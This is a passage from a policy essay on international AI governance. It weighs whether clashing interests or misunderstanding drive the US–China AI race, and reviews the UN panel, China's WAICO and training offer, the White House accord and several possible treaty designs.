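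Regional documents also overlap. The 2024 guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has seven principles, which Okolo and Raji consider similar to those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted all ten of UNESCO's principles in their 2023 Santiago Declaration and added an emphasis on indigenous knowledge. The African Union's strategy draws on Ubuntu, the idea that people exist through their relations with others.

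European and Chinese AI rules differ mostly in emphasis. Sarah Bosscha, who studies both, says in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the greatest difference is the Confucian value of harmony, which has no equivalent in EU rules. But the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that people have duties to their community, so even this idea is not foreign to Western law.

Agreement on principles is weak evidence of how governments will act. Gabbott notes that China uses AI to watch ethnic minorities despite the Beijing principles. Signing a list of values is easy, so the lists mainly show that differences in philosophy are not what prevents an agreement. They provide little evidence about whether either government would accept inspections or give up sales.

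### When better understanding would help

A simple model shows when misunderstanding matters. Suppose two leading countries each decide whether to race ahead with AI or hold back until safety research catches up. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, in invented units.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race, if a lead would fade | 8 | 4 |
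| Race, if a lead would last | 12 | 4 |

If a lead in AI would fade, the best outcome for two rival countries is for both to hold back. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than two-thirds. If a bad translation lowers its estimate from 75% to 60%, it will race, and both countries will lose, so translators and academic exchanges could be extremely valuable.

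If a lead would last, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 12 rather than 10 if the rival holds back, and 4 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both sides could therefore understand each other perfectly and still race. How much mistrust matters depends partly on whether governments believe a lead in AI could become permanent.

Inspections and penalties could change the second case. If racing alone always brought a penalty of 3, its value would fall from 12 to 9, and holding back together would again be the best outcome. But if inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the expected penalty would be 1.5, and racing alone would still be worth 10.5.

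### The evidence that interests matter more

In the debate about autonomous weapons, countries' positions have followed military strength much more closely than culture. By 2018, 28 countries supported a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and France opposed it, while China favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons in battle but not on developing them.

Shared culture has not guaranteed cooperation. When the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from foreigners in June 2026, it cut off its closest allies along with everyone else. China and the United States seem to understand their dispute over distillation quite well, but they disagree about who should profit from American models.

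The language barrier has also fallen since 2020, because AI now translates Chinese documents quickly and cheaply. If misunderstanding were the main problem, relations over AI should have improved. Instead, the United States has tightened its controls on chips. This evidence is imperfect, because the two countries have also quarrelled about trade and the war in Ukraine, and people who can read a rival's documents may not believe them.

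In his interview with Gabbott, ÓhÉigeartaigh himself treats interests as important. He says the real race is between American companies, and he worries that they use the fear of China to justify moving too fast. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, told the US Senate in 2018 that some privacy rules for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Better translations would not remove a misunderstanding that benefits powerful people.

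However, interests depend partly on beliefs. A government that overestimates its rival's spending tenfold will see more reason to race. Scholars' ability to correct such errors also depends on politics. According to figures from 2022 that Gabbott cites, American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more AI papers than researchers from any other pair of countries, but the number had fallen as tensions rose.

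On balance, conflicting interests explain more of the record since 2020 than misunderstanding does, and philosophical differences explain the least. This is fairly encouraging, because governments can change each other's interests with payments, inspections and threats, but they have no known way to negotiate away philosophical differences.

### The UN panel, Geneva and New Delhi

The UN has created two bodies that fit the paper's advice, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members come from every region, and the UN released their preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Governments then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Dialogue. Experts from such different countries agreed on a report, which supports the claim that specialists can cooperate across cultures.

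Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can compel anyone to act. Dickinson notes in *AI explained* that the panel's role is scientific, not regulatory, and the Dialogue is a place for governments to discuss their approaches. More than 40 sets of rules and ethical guidelines for AI already exist worldwide. The panel found them fragmented and inconsistent, and people have rarely tested whether they work.

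Britain, South Korea and France led the earlier high-level AI summits. Okolo and Raji criticised the absence of leadership from developing countries and saw India's turn as host as a hopeful sign. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres called for the $3 billion Global Fund on AI.

### China's offer

Xi Jinping has said that AI should be "an international public good" that benefits all humanity and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to People's Daily. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be stopped from using. Open-weight models come close to this definition, and people have downloaded Chinese ones more than 10 billion times, by the newspaper's count. Chips meet neither condition, because two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity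 at once and the owner can turn anyone away.

In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026), Xi made three promises for the next five years. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It would also set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and ASEAN, and help 30 countries use its AI system for weather warnings.

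China began the training almost at once with a seminar at Peking University from 7 to 12 September, announced by Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman. But the offer is small. If China divided 5,000 places equally among 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than eight a year. If every course lasted a week, the whole programme would provide about as much teaching as 100 people would receive in a year. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University defends it in People's Daily Overseas Edition, saying that trainees can teach others at home. That could multiply the benefit if they stay in their home countries.

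China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. They included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia were among those that signed at the end of July. The members have little culture in common, which is further evidence that culture does not decide who cooperates with whom.

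By November there were 38 founding members, about a fifth of the number of countries in the UN. China was the first to ratify the agreement, when its legislature's standing committee approved it on 6 November. Three days later, Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, said China was still working to make the organisation operational.

WAICO's priorities are to promote training and technical cooperation, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN. According to Yicai, its agreement covers aims, structure, decision-making and membership, though Yicai's summary does not mention funding. Yicai also reports that joining will put no "unnecessary" limits on a member's AI development. WAICO may therefore help poorer countries get Chinese technology and advice, but nothing so far suggests that it could restrain China.

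Guterres welcomed the new organisation and told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China also has its own reasons for founding it, since members may adopt Chinese standards and buy Chinese products. In his speech, Xi called for opposing "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Chinese officials usually describe American export controls. These motives do not make the training less useful to a Tanzanian engineer, but they suggest that China will share most readily where sharing also serves its interests.

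### The American position

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and prefers agreements with individual countries and companies. Its main recent step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

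None of these steps shares AI's gains with other countries, but they could still help people there indirectly. A safer model is safer wherever it is used, and foreign governments could learn a lot from the audits if the companies published them.

Supporters of the American approach can reasonably argue that ordinary trade already brings American models to most of the world, and that a global regulator might slow useful technology or give authoritarian governments a veto. But trade does not help people who cannot pay, and the withdrawal of June 2026 showed that foreign customers cannot be sure of keeping what they have bought.

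### Commitments and declarations

Most of what governments have agreed so far is either a forum or a promise that nobody can enforce.

| Initiative | Money or help | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Reports that any government can use | None |
| Global Dialogue in Geneva | None; a place for discussion | None |
| Proposed Global Fund on AI | $3 billion target, no announced donors by July 2026 | None; contributions would be voluntary |
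| China's training places | 5,000 over five years; teaching has begun | None; depends on China |
| WAICO | No published budget in the summary of its agreement | None announced |
| White House accord | None for other countries | Voluntary, but with deadlines and outside auditors |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | None for lagging nations | Legally binding on countries that ratify it |

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024 and was the first binding international treaty on AI. Sixteen countries had signed it by July 2025. None belonged to what Okolo and Raji call the Global Majority (the historically marginalised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania), although five Latin American countries had helped to draft it.

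Of the initiatives in the table, only China's training already gives poorer countries practical help. The only binding agreement does not share wealth, and no initiative combines a large transfer with a way to enforce it.

### What global stewardship would need

Global stewardship means managing AI and its gains on behalf of all countries through shared rules, institutions and transfers. It would require at least five things, and the world has made the most progress on the first.

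Governments need shared evidence, because they cannot bargain sensibly if they disagree about what AI can do. The UN panel plans a full report in 2027 and shorter briefs in between. Its access to evidence is limited, since companies carry out many of the safety tests on their own models and can refuse to let outsiders repeat them.

**A voice for lagging nations.** If each country had one vote, the leading nations would probably refuse to be bound by the result. If votes were allocated by computing power, the United States could outvote everyone else combined. One compromise is a double majority, in which a decision needs support from most countries and from those that supply most of the money or compute. Each group could block the other, which protects both but makes decisions slow. Small countries would also need experts. Fourteen Pacific island states, for example, could share one team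 of negotiators and model testers.

A supplier of AI models could promise hospitals, schools and power companies abroad 90 days' notice before cutting them off, so that they had time to switch to another model. The US government would be very unlikely to accept such a delay for a model it considered dangerous, but it might accept one for older models, which are good enough for most public services.

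Voluntary funding falls when donors lose interest. If every government instead paid 0.01% of its national income, the total would be about $11 billion a year, nearly four times the target for the whole Global Fund.

Outsiders can check some promises easily. They could record how many people China trains in AI, how long the courses last and how many graduates still work on AI in their home countries three years later. A foreign ministry briefing noted that China published a progress report on its AI training and support in October, but a donor's report on itself is a weak check.

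Limits on dangerous AI would be much harder to verify. Epoch AI could make only a rough estimate of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger data centre from satellite images, and such images cannot show whether a data centre is translating documents or training a model to design weapons. Inspectors would have to go inside or rely on monitoring devices in the chips, and each side would fear that the other was using inspections to spy.

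### Four possible designs

In a framework convention, countries first sign a general treaty that sets goals and schedules regular meetings, then negotiate stricter agreements, called protocols, under it. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. Their 1985 convention required little more than research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade with countries that did not join, and members later added a fund to help poorer countries comply.

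The ozone case makes the method look more effective than it is. Governments gave up little because companies could replace the chemicals at a fairly low cost, but no country has a similarly easy substitute for leading in AI.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Countries can join before they agree on details | May stay vague for years |
| Inspection agency, like the one for nuclear energy | Could verify promises | Useless for limits on the leaders unless they admit inspectors |
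| Club of willing countries | Can start quickly and reward members | May split the world into American and Chinese blocs |
| Deal between the United States and China | Would cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters | Gives other countries no voice |

A convention could combine these designs, starting with the panel's reports, training and funding, then adding an access protocol, and leaving inspections until the two leading powers were ready. Guterres has supported an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency since at least 2023, but even that agency depends on states letting its inspectors in.

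The greatest danger of starting with a vague convention is that governments will treat signing it as the achievement. To guard against this, the treaty can set dates for the first protocols. It can also give members something useful from the start, such as shared computing time, which they would lose if they left.

### What can go ahead without the two leaders

Poorer countries can get much of the help they need without agreement between the United States and China. Regional groups can buy AI services together, adapt open-weight models to local languages and test them for local dangers. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI in Kigali, alongside a proposed $60 billion fund. That fund would be 20 times the size of the one Guterres proposed.

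Lagging nations can also accept help from both sides. WAICO's members remain free to cooperate with others, according to Yicai, and Brazil has joined WAICO while also following the OECD's principles. A country that can credibly turn to either supplier will usually get better terms from both. Working with both becomes harder if either leader starts to demand loyalty in return for access.

The United States and China could each make some promises without waiting for the other, because these steps would not weaken either country in a race. The United States could guarantee notice before it cut off foreign hospitals, and China could fund its training programme through an independent body that published the results.

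Limits on the most capable AI would depend mainly on the United States and China. A treaty on large training runs signed by every other UN member would have covered only about 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters in 2025. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could put pressure on both countries by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but all three rely on the United States for their defence.
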